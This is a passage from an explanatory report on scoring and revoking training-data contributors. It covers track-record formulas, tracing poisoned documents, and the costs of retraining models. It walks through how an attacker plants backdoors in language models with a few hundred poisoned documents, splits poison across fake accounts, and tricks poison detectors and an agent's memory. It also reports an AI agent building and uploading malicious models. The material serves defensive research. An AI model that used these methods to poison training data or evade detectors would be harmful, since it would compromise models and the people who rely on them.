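The last row is the best possible choice. It includes B despite its larger discrepancy, because the extra data is worth having, and drops C. If the developer doubled λ to 100, C would get about 15%.

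Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 100 trusted reviews of each product and 100 reviews of each other product. Their weighting had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for weighting all the data equally. In a separate test with images, they corrupted varying numbers of the 59 outside sources. When all 59 were corrupted, the method did about as well as training on the trusted data alone, which is the best result possible in that case. Both tests used simple linear classifiers, for which discrepancies are fairly easy to estimate, and estimating them for a large language model would be much harder.

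A developer may not need a reference set if most sources are honest. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that a model can still approach the best possible accuracy if attackers control fewer than half of the sources. Their algorithm compares every source with every other and keeps those that are close to at least half of the rest. Honest sources pass because they resemble each other, while a manipulated source can pass only by resembling at least one honest source, which limits the damage it can do.

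They also proved that merging all the sources and training on the result can fail, even with unlimited data. If attackers control 10% of the sources, there are cases where a perfect model is possible but the model trained on the merged data has at least a 5% chance of an error rate above 1.4%. Keeping the sources separate makes the better result possible, which is a good theoretical argument for provenance records.

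The proof has two conditions that the web doesn't meet. All honest sources must supply the same kind of data, but an honest website in a small language looks very different from most others. Each source must also supply plenty of examples, but many web accounts have written only a handful of posts, and adding more sources doesn't make up for that.

Even where the conditions hold, neither method gives much protection against a backdoor. Suppose 2.5% of B's documents in the example above were poison, the same share as in X's work. If the error on each document is between 0 and 1, the poison can raise B's discrepancy from 0.2 to at most 0.225, which would lower B's weight only from 43% to 41%. The 2020 proof concerns average error on ordinary data, which almost never contains the trigger, so a model could meet the guarantee and still have the backdoor.

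### Track records

A score can also build up from checks of a contributor's past work. Wu and Konstantinidis argue that scoring systems should add the results of one-off checks to a long-term record. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, does this with a simple formula:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good results and s the number of bad ones. The formula gives the probability that the next result will be good, assuming every rate of good results was equally likely before the first check. A contributor with no record starts at 0.5.

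Suppose a developer checks a random 100 of X's documents, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing all the poison.

| Contributor | Good results | Bad results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no checks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Honest newcomer | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| X, if the checks find three poisoned documents | 97 | 3 | 0.96 |
| X, if the checks find none | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |

X therefore scores higher than the honest newcomer even after the developer has caught it three times. To correct this, the developer could count each confirmed case of poisoning as 100 bad results, which would cut X's score to 0.25. But 100 is arbitrary, and it is simpler to revoke X after one confirmed case, whatever its score.

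A contributor can also get a high score on weak evidence. After 100 clean checks, the developer can be 95% confident only that less than about 3% of the contributor's work is bad. X, with 2.5% of documents poisoned, could therefore pass all 100 checks. The chance of that is 8% if the reader recognises every poisoned document they check, and about 78% if they recognise only one in ten.

Contributors can also rate each other. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more influence to ratings from people who are themselves highly rated:

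tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ

The trust in person i is tᵢ, c₁ᵢ is the share of person 1's positive ratings that went to person i, and pᵢ is the share of initial trust that the operator gave to person i. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the initial trust counts. A computer starts with a guess at the scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

Suppose a developer hires three annotators, Maya, Noor and Otto, gives all the initial trust to Maya, and sets *a* to 0.2. Maya divides her positive ratings equally between the other two, Noor gives all of hers to Maya, and Otto gives all of his to Noor. The final scores are 0.47 for Maya, 0.34 for Noor and 0.19 for Otto. Noor ranks above Otto because she receives his positive ratings as well as half of Maya's. The scores always add up to 1, so they rank people but do not give the probability that a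 particular person is honest.

Like PGP's web of trust, EigenTrust is better suited to hired annotators than to the open web, where links between sites are a poor substitute for ratings. It also relies on contributors to recognize poison, and they will rate X's well if it reads like routine technical writing. Jia Tan earned trust this way, through two years of useful work on XZ Utils.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to its source

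The developer can instead start with something harmful the model did and look for the training documents that caused it. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. It compares how the example would change the model's parameters with the parameter change that would affect the answer.

Influence functions alone are often too imprecise to find poison. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves them for image classifiers. The method starts with one image that the model gets wrong because of the poison. It gives the image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and recalculates every training example's influence. The influence of poisoned examples tends to drop sharply because these changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The method repeats this with many alterations and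 flags the examples whose influence drops almost every time.

The researchers tried three attacks on each of two image collections, then retrained the models without the flagged examples. The attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six cases. With the next best methods, it fell below 5% in three.

The method also flagged many clean images. In one case, it found all 125 poisoned images, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it flagged about 4,300 of the 50,000 images. This is acceptable if the only consequence is that the model trains on slightly less data, but revoking everyone who supplied a flagged image would be very unfair.

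With provenance records, the developer could count the flags for each contributor. If the method worked equally well on text, an honest contributor with 10,000 documents would have about 840 flags and X about 1,070. That difference is too large to be chance if false flags fall at random, but they probably don't. They may cluster around certain subjects, so an honest contributor who writes about the same subject as the poison could have as many flags as X.

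The developer wouldn't have to find every poisoned document this way. In another of the six cases, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the flagged images stopped the attack because a few images had done nearly all the damage. Once the developer has confirmed even one poisoned document and traced it to X, they can use the provenance record to find the rest of X's work.

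Tracing is harder in language models, as a recent benchmark in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) shows. The researchers wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects with the help of language models, and trained nine models on them. They then asked questions that only these articles could answer, sometimes in disguised wording, and tested whether different methods could identify the article behind each answer. The best standard text search put a correct article in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking model trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time.

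The best method missed about half the time in a collection of a few thousand articles and their variants, and a real corpus has many millions of documents. Also, the benchmark tests whether a method can find the document that supports a fact, while a trust scheme needs to find the document that caused a harmful answer, which isn't always the one that supports it.

A backdoor can be easier to trace than an ordinary fact if its output is distinctive. An agent that downloads a program from an attacker's server must have learned the server's address somewhere, and the developer can search the corpus for it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares ways of tracing malicious code suggestions to poisoned training files. One method uses a language model to judge whether a single training file was responsible for the reported case. Another searches for likely files, removes any it confirms as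 poisoned, and repeats until the remaining files appear safe. Searching first is essential for a large corpus, because running a language model on each of 100 million documents would be very expensive.

Tracing can therefore work when ordinary performance is unchanged, as long as someone has reported the harmful behaviour. Until then, X's record stays clean, so tracing is better suited to deciding on a revocation than to deciding whose data to accept.

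### Exclude, weight or label?

A developer can use a score to exclude a source, give it less weight, or label its documents so that the model learns where they came from.

**Excluding** a source is the simplest option and the most reliable against a known attacker. It is hard to choose the cut-off, especially for sources with no record. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that looks up web documents to answer questions. One of its settings keeps only documents from domains with a trust score of at least 0.7. Any domain missing from the ratings gets 0, so a new website is treated like a known source of false news.

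A language model can make the same mistake when asked to rate unfamiliar sites. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave a new domain a low rating because it could find no information about it. Human raters had also rated the site low, but the researchers considered the model's answer unreliable because it rested on a lack of evidence. A better system would store the score and the amount of evidence separately, so the developer could check unknown sources instead of rejecting them.

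**Weighting** keeps more data. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system that weighs claims from web pages and deliberately limits the effect of trust so that agreement between sources matters most. Moving from the least to the most trusted kind of domain adds at most 0.35 to a claim's score, while the first independent source that supports the claim adds 0.69. Each further source adds less, and the third adds only 0.29, so a domain's reputation can outweigh it.

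An experiment with an AI agent's memory shows how hard it is to find the right weight. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes an agent that stored notes from past conversations and looked them up to answer questions. When 360 plainly worded false notes, about 1.2% of the total, came in through an untrusted channel, the agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter designed to catch malicious content rejected none of the false notes, because nothing in their text showed that they were false.

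The agent ranked notes by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for trust. Karunanidhi tried two weights for trust:

| Notes in memory | Accuracy without trust weighting | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notes from an untrusted channel | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| No false notes, but the true answers came from an untrusted channel | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

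The lower weight, which was the product's default, made no significant difference. The false notes used the same words as the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the true ones, and trust at this weight could offset only 0.175. The higher weight could offset 0.544, but it restored less than a third of the lost accuracy. It also pushed every true answer out of the results when the true answers came from an untrusted channel.

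Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in this kind of formula and suggests limiting the share of results that can come from untrusted channels. Nobody has yet tested that design on this system.

Weighting has a similar weakness in training and in looking up notes. In training, a developer can give X half the normal weight by using a random half of its documents. The model would then train on about 125 of the 250 poisoned ones, and Souly and colleagues did not test a number that low. Half weight might stop the attack, but the developer would have no good reason to rely on it. Weighting makes more sense for sources of doubtful quality than for sources that may be malicious.

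**Labelling** keeps all the data and adds information about its source. Badoni and colleagues describe a method called MeCo, which shows the model each document's web address during training. Models trained this way learned more from the same amount of text, even when anonymous codes replaced the addresses. This suggests that grouping documents by source is useful on its own.

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets and taught them to give the label of the dataset behind an answer whenever a special code appeared in the request. The models gave the right label about 96% of the time. A separate small model trained only to recognise the datasets did slightly better, at about 98%. The developer could also add a dataset's label to a request to make the model refuse almost every question related to that dataset and still answer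 nearly all others, without retraining.

A developer could use such a refusal as an emergency measure while deciding what to do about a bad source. But the five datasets covered fairly distinct material, such as medical conversations and questions about dangerous knowledge, while X's documents might cover the same subjects as thousands of other people's. Mo and colleagues also did not report testing the method on a hidden backdoor. And the developer would have to give X its own label before training, when it had no reason to suspect X.

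## How can attackers game the scores and the revocations?

Every score depends on a source's record, which an attacker can interfere with. Contributor X could spread poisoned data over many accounts, abandon any account that gets caught, or behave well until the developer stops checking. X could also steal a trusted account or get the developer to revoke an honest contributor.

### Splitting one contributor into many

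Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party secretly runs. X could publish its 10,000 documents through 250 accounts instead of one, so that each account holds 40 documents, one of which is poisoned.

| | One account | 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per account | 10,000 | 40 |
| Poisoned documents per account | 250 | 1 |
| Chance that 100 random checks of X's work find any poison | 92% | 92% |
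| Poisoned documents removed by revoking one account | 250 | 1 |
| Average checks needed to cut the poison to 100 documents or fewer | About 40 | About 6,000 |

The developer is just as likely to find some poison, because it still reads 100 of the same 10,000 documents. But each poisoned document it finds now exposes only one account. On average, it would catch two or three accounts, and revoking those would leave more than 247 poisoned documents in the corpus. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so the developer would want to catch at least 150 of the accounts. That would take about 24 checks per account, if the reader recognises the poison every time.

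A trust score would not single these accounts out. Even if the developer read all 40 documents from one account and found the one bad document, the account would still have a beta reputation score of 0.95.

Attackers already run campaigns with thousands of malicious projects. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a single campaign that used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small hosted apps) and 1,559 GitHub repositories. One account can own many projects, so these counts don't show how many accounts the campaign used. HEAL Security's *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports 575 malicious add-ons for AI agents under only 13 accounts, mostly the work of two attackers. That is about 44 add-ons per account, so these attackers did not spread their work across many accounts.

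Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that a large system cannot rule out Sybil identities, where one participant poses as many, unless a central authority verifies identities. In his model, computers have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. A computer can require a newcomer to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But an attacker with 250 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 250 puzzles at once and pass as 250 participants. If the checks happen at different times, one ordinary computer can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of identities.

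Vouching has the same problem. If a system accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for, *q* dishonest members can admit as many fake members as they like. A single attacker can also exploit honest members who don't coordinate their checks. In a community of 1,000 where any two members can admit a newcomer, the attacker could approach 500 separate pairs, using a different name with each.

A central authority helps only if it can stop people from registering twice, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for this.

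Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule for calculating reputation can resist attacks that use fake accounts. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, not who the people are. An attacker can copy the whole community with fake accounts that give each other the same ratings. One of the fakes then has the same position as the best-rated honest member, so a symmetric rule gives it the same score.

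A rule that starts from people the developer already trusts is not symmetric, but it may still be open to manipulation. In the earlier example with three annotators, for instance, EigenTrust gave Noor a score of 0.34. If she creates a fake annotator and the two give all their positive ratings to each other, her score rises to 0.40 and the fake annotator gets 0.32. Maya's score falls from 0.47 to 0.20, even though the developer gave her all the initial trust.

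Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which rules based on paths or flows resist fake accounts. A maximum-flow rule treats each rating as a pipe of limited capacity, and a contributor's score is the most trust that could flow to them from the developer's own reviewers. X's fake accounts can add any number of pipes between themselves, but this doesn't widen the pipes that lead in from outside. Each fake account could still score as high as X, so the developer should also limit the total trust that reaches all accounts together. Cheng and Friedman's conditions depend on what counts as a gain for the attacker. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues define that gain more rigorously and propose stronger requirements.

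Few authors on the open web rate each other, so once the developer catches one account, it has to look for other connections between that account and the rest. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) reports that researchers traced one malware operation to a cluster of linked public personas. If a developer could do this for X, one confirmed document would again lead to all 10,000. Shared payment details would be good evidence of a connection, but a shared subject or writing style would not, because many honest writers have those in common.

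### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Attackers benefit from it whenever a newcomer gets a better score than a known offender. In the earlier example, counting each confirmed poisoning as 100 bad results cut X's score to 0.25. A newcomer starts at 0.50, so X could double its score by opening a new account.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that if people can change their names for free, a community has to treat every newcomer with suspicion, which disadvantages honest newcomers until they have proved themselves. For example, the developer could start everyone at 0.25 by replacing the 2 in the beta formula with a 4. An honest newcomer would then need 26 clean checks instead of 8 to reach a score of 0.9. Friedman and Resnick also considered charging entry fees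 and having a trusted intermediary issue each person only one pseudonym.

The Hugging Face account that came back within five hours in November 2026 did so by an even simpler method, a change of username. According to ThreatRoundup, which summarises a report by the security company JFrog, the permanent account number stayed the same. A developer could therefore have caught the second malicious model by checking a list of banned account numbers, but not a list of banned usernames. Hugging Face showed no warning for that model. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded both models, so returning had taken its operator very little effort.

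A new account would also have had a new number. The developer can still compare a newcomer's documents with those of revoked contributors. X needs 9,750 harmless documents to hide its poison, and if it uploads the same ones again, even a simple search for duplicates will find them. X could have a language model write new ones, though at some expense.

### Earning trust and then spending it

Some attackers build up a good record first, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. The amount of harm they can do before their score falls depends on the scoring rule. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, calculated this for chatbots that look up documents to answer questions. Their rule keeps two running totals for each source:

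- *a* is the evidence that the source supplies poison.
- *b* is the evidence that it supplies harmless documents.

Each time someone judges one of the source's documents, the system multiplies both totals by λ, a number slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. It then adds 1 to *a* if the document was poisoned, or to *b* if it was harmless. The estimated chance that the next document is poisoned is π = a / (a + b). The system compares this with π₀, the chance for a source with no record:

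κ = [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A source with κ below 1 has earned extra trust, and one with κ above 1 gets less trust than a newcomer.

Suppose λ is 0.98 and X has supplied harmless documents for a long time. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is about 50. It can't go higher, because at 50 each new document adds 1 and fading removes 1. This is a useful property, since X can't save up unlimited trust. If X now supplies nothing but poison, the number of judged poisonings before κ reaches 1 is

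n = ln(1 / (1 − π₀)) / ln(1 / λ), rounded up.

In Kumar and Sahaym's system, π₀ was 0.343, which gives 0.420 / 0.0202 = 20.8, so the source loses its advantage at the 21st poisoned document. Their settings make evidence of poison fade more slowly than evidence of good behaviour, with λ at 0.995 for *a* and 0.98 for *b*. This lowers the number of poisoned documents needed to 19. If π₀ is 0.05 instead, it falls to 3.

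Both values of π₀ are far too high for a training corpus. They suit a test with a lot of poison, whereas only 0.00025% of the example corpus is poisoned. The first judged poisoning moves *a* from 0 to 1 and *b* from 50 to 49, so π becomes 2%. If π₀ is lower than that, one case puts X below a newcomer. The formula therefore supports the simple policy of revoking a source after one confirmed poisoning.

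A source can also mix good and bad documents indefinitely. With Kumar and Sahaym's settings and a π₀ of 0.343, it keeps its advantage as long as less than 11.5% of its judged documents are poisoned. With a π₀ of 0.05, the limit is 1.3%. X, with 2.5% poisoned, would keep its good standing forever at the higher π₀ but eventually lose it at the lower one.

All these counts start only when someone judges a document to be poisoned, and nobody has a reason to look while the backdoor is dormant. So *a* stays at 0 even after the model has learned from all 250 of X's poisoned documents.

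Timing also favours the attacker in training. A chatbot's operator can block a source after the first bad answer and so prevent the next one, but a developer who trains on a finished corpus uses all of X's documents before the model has given any answers.

A good record should therefore never exempt a source from checks. The developer could check a random sample from every source and use the score only to decide which sources need extra checks. This takes more work, most of which will be spent reading harmless documents from honest people.

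### Stealing a trusted account

An attacker can sometimes steal a reputation faster than they could build one. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 6,003 datasets.

Few of these keys would help anyone poison training data, because most give access to databases, cloud services and similar systems. Only 237 let their holder change files on Hugging Face, and 223 gave full write access to GitHub repositories. The company found no working npm or PyPI keys.

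But an attacker may need only one key. One of the GitHub keys belonged to the founder of a widely used registry of tools for AI agents. The founder's account was linked to an organisation with more than 178,000 stars across its repositories. A poisoned file sent from such an account would appear to come from a contributor with an excellent record.

If the developer knows when the theft happened, it can apply a cut-off date, as it would for a website that changes owners. This is fair to the owner, but it also lets X claim, once caught, that someone else was using its account. The hosting platform's login records might show whether that is true. Without them, the developer should not restore any documents on X's word alone.

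Platforms can make stolen access keys less useful by having them expire within days and by asking the owner to confirm each upload. These measures burden honest owners, especially those who publish automatically.

### Faking the evidence behind a score

Popularity is easy to fake. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined a malicious Hugging Face repository with 667 likes and 244,000 downloads. Most of the accounts behind the likes looked automatically generated, and the download count may have been false too. Fake popularity could even affect provenance records. The Stack v2 keeps one file from each group of near-copies, and an attacker with enough fake stars could make that file their own.

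Automatic poison detectors are harder to fool, but Kumar and Sahaym found that many published tests overstate how well they work. Each poisoned passage in these tests contains the exact question that the attacker wants to influence, which makes the passage easy to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from one set of poisoned passages, the share missed by a detector called RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

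The researchers also attacked their own detector with a program that repeatedly changed words in each poisoned document and checked whether the detector let it through. With up to 500 attempts per document, 97.7% of the documents got past. This attack depends on feedback, so a developer should not tell contributors immediately which documents it has rejected. Honest contributors would then have to wait to find out what they did wrong.

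Attackers can also game scores that measure a source's effect on a model. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model on their own machines and send only their changes to the model to a central server. The server can score each party by how much its changes help, and reward it accordingly. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks in which a party crafts its changes either to raise its own score or to lower a rival's. Both attacks worked in a variety of scenarios. They are meant to leave the model's performance largely intact, so a server that checks only for a drop in performance could easily miss them.

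The scores were unreliable even without an attacker. They changed substantially when Pejo and colleagues changed the method for combining the parties' work, although some of these methods are meant to protect the model from malicious parties.

A person who supplies text can game the scores by copying another source's data, even without precise control over the model. Suppose an honest publisher's data raises a model's accuracy by 10 points, and an attacker submits an exact copy of it. Leaving out either source now makes no difference, so a leave-one-out test gives both of them 0. Some developers might instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the improvement each source makes when it joins the training data, across every possible order of joining. The publisher and the copy would then get 5 points each. If the attacker submits four copies under different names,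 they get 8 of the 10 points and the publisher gets 2.

Removing duplicates before calculating the scores would stop this as long as the developer keeps the original, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who paraphrases the publisher's text.

### Framing an honest source

An attacker might want a developer to revoke an honest source because that would remove a competitor from the market for training data or keep a newspaper's reporting out of a model. Without breaking into anything, they could post a poisoned comment on the newspaper's website and then report the site. With code, they could submit a poisoned file under a rival's name and email address, which Git doesn't check.

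Under Kumar and Sahaym's formulas, a few false accusations might be enough to wipe out the advantage an honest source has earned. Their rule treats an honest source falsely judged to have supplied some poison exactly like a source that really supplied that much. With a π₀ of 0.05, false verdicts on 1.3% of the honest source's judged documents would be enough. If evidence of poison and evidence of good behaviour faded at the same rate, the figure would be 5%. Making evidence of poison last longer is a sensible defence against attackers who earn trust and then abuse it, but it makes honest sources easier to frame.

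Wu and Konstantinidis observe that reputations usually grow slowly and can collapse quickly. Revocation after one confirmed case of poisoning is the extreme version, because a single false case can destroy a reputation built over years. A developer with this policy has to set a high standard of proof and should confirm both that the document is poisoned and that the accused source supplied it. An account's login record or a valid signature would be evidence that the source supplied it, but a name on the document would not.

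### Making removal expensive

An attacker can also prepare for revocation by supplying data that is unusually hard to remove. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) demonstrated this against a fast removal method for simple linear models. The method estimates how the model would have turned out without the removed data and adjusts it accordingly, instead of retraining it. Each adjustment is slightly wrong, so the method keeps a running total of the possible error. When the total passes a limit, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about 1,000 times as long as one adjustment.

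The attacker makes small changes to their own data so that removing it adds as much as possible to the total. The researchers first tried this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The developer could normally remove an average of 132 examples before having to retrain, but only about 8 with the attacker's examples. The model was as accurate as before, so the developer couldn't have noticed the attack from its performance. On four datasets, the attack reduced the number of removals between retrainings by 67% to 94%. It worked about as well when the attacker used similar data instead of the developer's.

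If an adjustment takes 1 unit of compute and retraining takes 1,000, these figures imply that the attack raises the average compute per removal from about 8.5 units to 110.

The developer could make the model less sensitive to individual examples. With the strongest settings that Marchant and colleagues tried, even the attacked model handled an average of 512 removals before retraining, but its accuracy was 92.0% instead of about 95%. The developer could also reject examples with an unusually large influence on the model, but this would exclude some examples from honest contributors, and those may be the most informative ones.

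The attack matters less for a developer that would retrain from scratch anyway, since the attack can't increase the computation a full retraining takes. Marchant and colleagues also tested only linear models, which are far simpler than language models. In their scenario, the attacker requests the removals, as people can under privacy law, and submits the requests one at a time. In a trust scheme, the developer chooses when to revoke and can remove many sources together. Sybil identities weaken this advantage. If the developer discovers X's 250 accounts over several months, it must either remove data repeatedly or leave known poison in the model while it waits to find more accounts.

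### Who pays for the countermeasures?

Each general countermeasure makes some attacks harder, but honest people bear part of the cost.

| Countermeasure | Attacks it hinders | Main weakness | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or identity check for each account | Sybil identities, whitewashing | Rich attackers can pay, and thieves use existing accounts | Poor contributors and those who need anonymity |
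| Refundable deposit | Whitewashing, spending earned trust | The attacker loses money only if the developer catches them | People with little cash and victims of framing |
| Delay before use | Poison that someone soon notices | Dormant backdoors remain unnoticed | New sources and users who want recent information |
| Cap on each source's share | Large attacks from few accounts | The attacker can open more accounts | Large honest sources |
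| Appeals | Framing | Attackers learn how the developer finds poison | The developer's staff, and the accused while they wait |

Fees and deposits require an agreement between the developer and the contributor. Most people who post on the web never asked to be in a training corpus and would not pay to join one. These measures therefore suit paid annotators, licensed publishers and people who upload datasets.

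Traupman describes systems that make new users spend computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. Computing time is a weak barrier because, as Douceur showed, an attacker can use the same computer to create one account after another. CAPTCHAs are less useful now that AI agents can operate websites. A monetary fee is a better barrier because an attacker can't use the same $10 to pay for two accounts.

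Caps and fees work better together. To keep poison at 2.5% of each account's documents, X needs 10,000 documents in total. X would need 10 accounts under a cap of 1,000 documents per account, and 250 under a cap of 40. If each account needs its own domain, at about $10 a year, the lower cap raises X's cost from $100 to $2,500. This might deter a hobbyist, but hardly a government or a criminal group. With the same cap of 40 and the same share of poison, the agent backdoor that needed half a million poisoned documents would take 500,000 domains, or about $5 million.

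A cap of 40 would also exclude nearly all of Wikipedia. The developer would have to raise the cap for sources with good records, which would give attackers a reason to build a good record.

The developer could hold back part of paid annotators' wages as a deposit and release it after a year if nobody has confirmed any poison in their work. If each of X's 250 accounts had a $100 deposit, X would have $25,000 tied up. But 100 checks would catch only two or three accounts, so X would lose about $250. An independent party should hold the deposits, because a developer that keeps forfeited ones would profit from every guilty verdict.

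A delay would have worked well against some recent attacks. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor within five weeks, and Hugging Face disabled the malicious models of November 2026 within days of the scan that found them. Some delay is already normal for web text. The crawls in Dolma 3 ended in December 2024, and Ai2 published the model trained on it in 2025. Just before training, a developer could check again whether anyone has reported a source since the crawl. Delay would be a bigger drawback for material that must be current, such as news and code for new software.

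Appeals are the main protection against framing, but they work only if the accused can see the evidence. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could show them the document and explain why it believes they wrote it, without revealing how the detector scored it. The developer can stop using the source at once, since that is easy to reverse, and wait for the appeal's result before changing any trained model. People who publish anonymously would still be at a disadvantage, because they might have to reveal who they are to prove that someone else wrote the poison.

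## What does it cost to retrain without a revoked contributor?

If X's appeal fails, the most reliable way to remove X's influence is to retrain the model without X's documents. The compute costs about $3 million for a good open model from 2025 and about $500 million for a leading commercial model from that year. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint saves very little, because X's documents are scattered through the whole training run.

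### An open model and a frontier model

According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 took about 56 days to train and evaluate its largest model, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Ai2 used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting them for that long at $2 per chip per hour would cost $2.75 million.

Developers of the most capable AI models rarely publish how much computing, money or electricity training took. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These estimates are rough because they depend on vague public statements from xAI. On 100,000 H100s, that much computing would take about 100 days. That is similar to the training time of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

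Newer models have probably cost more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows frontier training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, a model one year newer than Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion to retrain. But repeating an old run gets cheaper, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If rental prices fall to match, the Grok 4 run would cost about a third less after a year.

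A rerun also costs much less than the original project because the developer already knows which methods work. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the computing time for the Olmo 3 models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models made up about 10% to 23% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

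The largest developers could afford an occasional retraining. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $490 million retraining would be about 5% of one quarter's spending. But no developer could pay that much for each of several hundred revoked contributors, and chips used to repeat an old run aren't available to train a new model.

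### What else has to be repeated

After pretraining a new base model, the developer must repeat everything it did to the old one. Post-training took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days. Ai2 ran some stages several times with different settings, because the best settings depend on the base model. Leaving out 0.01% of the documents should change the base model very little, so the developer could probably reuse the old settings.

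The compute needed for post-training depends heavily on the kind of model. Morrison and colleagues report about 97,000 chip-hours for the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model and 7,100 for the version that answers directly. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model generated huge numbers of practice answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens each.

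After retraining, the developer has to repeat its safety tests. Chance strongly affects training, as the widely differing runs in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment showed, so good results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one. If the developer knows X's trigger, it should also try it on the new model, in case someone else supplied copies of the poison. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 covers only training, so testing would add to it.

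Releasing the retrained model also takes time. Businesses that have built products on the old model will want to test the new version before they switch, and many will expect the developer to keep the old one running until they have finished.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A developer that has saved checkpoints may not have to start from the beginning. It can find the revoked contributor's first document in the training order, load the last checkpoint from before that point, and retrain from there without the contributor's documents. This method is called replay.

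The saving depends on how early the first document appears. Suppose X's *k* documents are at random positions in a single pass through the corpus. They divide the run into *k* + 1 stretches: one before the first document, one after the last, and the rest in between. No stretch is special, so each has the same average length, 1/(*k* + 1) of the run. The developer can keep only the first stretch, which means that the average share to be replayed is

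1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

The table applies this to a 45-day run, about the length of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. It assumes a steady pace and a checkpoint in exactly the right place.

| Documents to remove | Average share replayed | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22.5 days |
| 10 | 90.9% | 4 days |
| 250 | 99.6% | 4.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 6.5 minutes |

Real savings would be smaller. Developers save checkpoints only at intervals, so the last usable one may be from hours before X's first document. Some developers also train on certain documents more than once, which gives those documents more chances to appear early.

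Checkpoints are far more useful when the revoked contributor worked only on post-training, because the developer can keep the base model. If a revoked annotator's work entered Olmo 3 only in the last stages of the reasoning model, repeating those stages would take about 97,000 chip-hours, or about 8% of the computing time for the whole model. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $190,000. For the version that answers directly, the cost would be about $14,000.

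### Replaying a run exactly

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025; unrelated to the contributor X in this example) tested whether replay can produce exactly the model that would have existed without certain documents. This is hard because the trained model depends on the order of the documents, on random numbers, and even on the order in which a chip adds up figures.

The developer therefore has to record several things while the original run is under way:

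- the identifier of every training example, in order
- the random seed for each small batch, which lets the software generate the same random numbers again
- the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the model
- the points at which the software updates the model's parameters
- checkpoints that include the optimizer state, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each update
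- the exact software versions, settings and type of chip.

These records are small, apart from the checkpoints. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and list of identifiers took up 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes.

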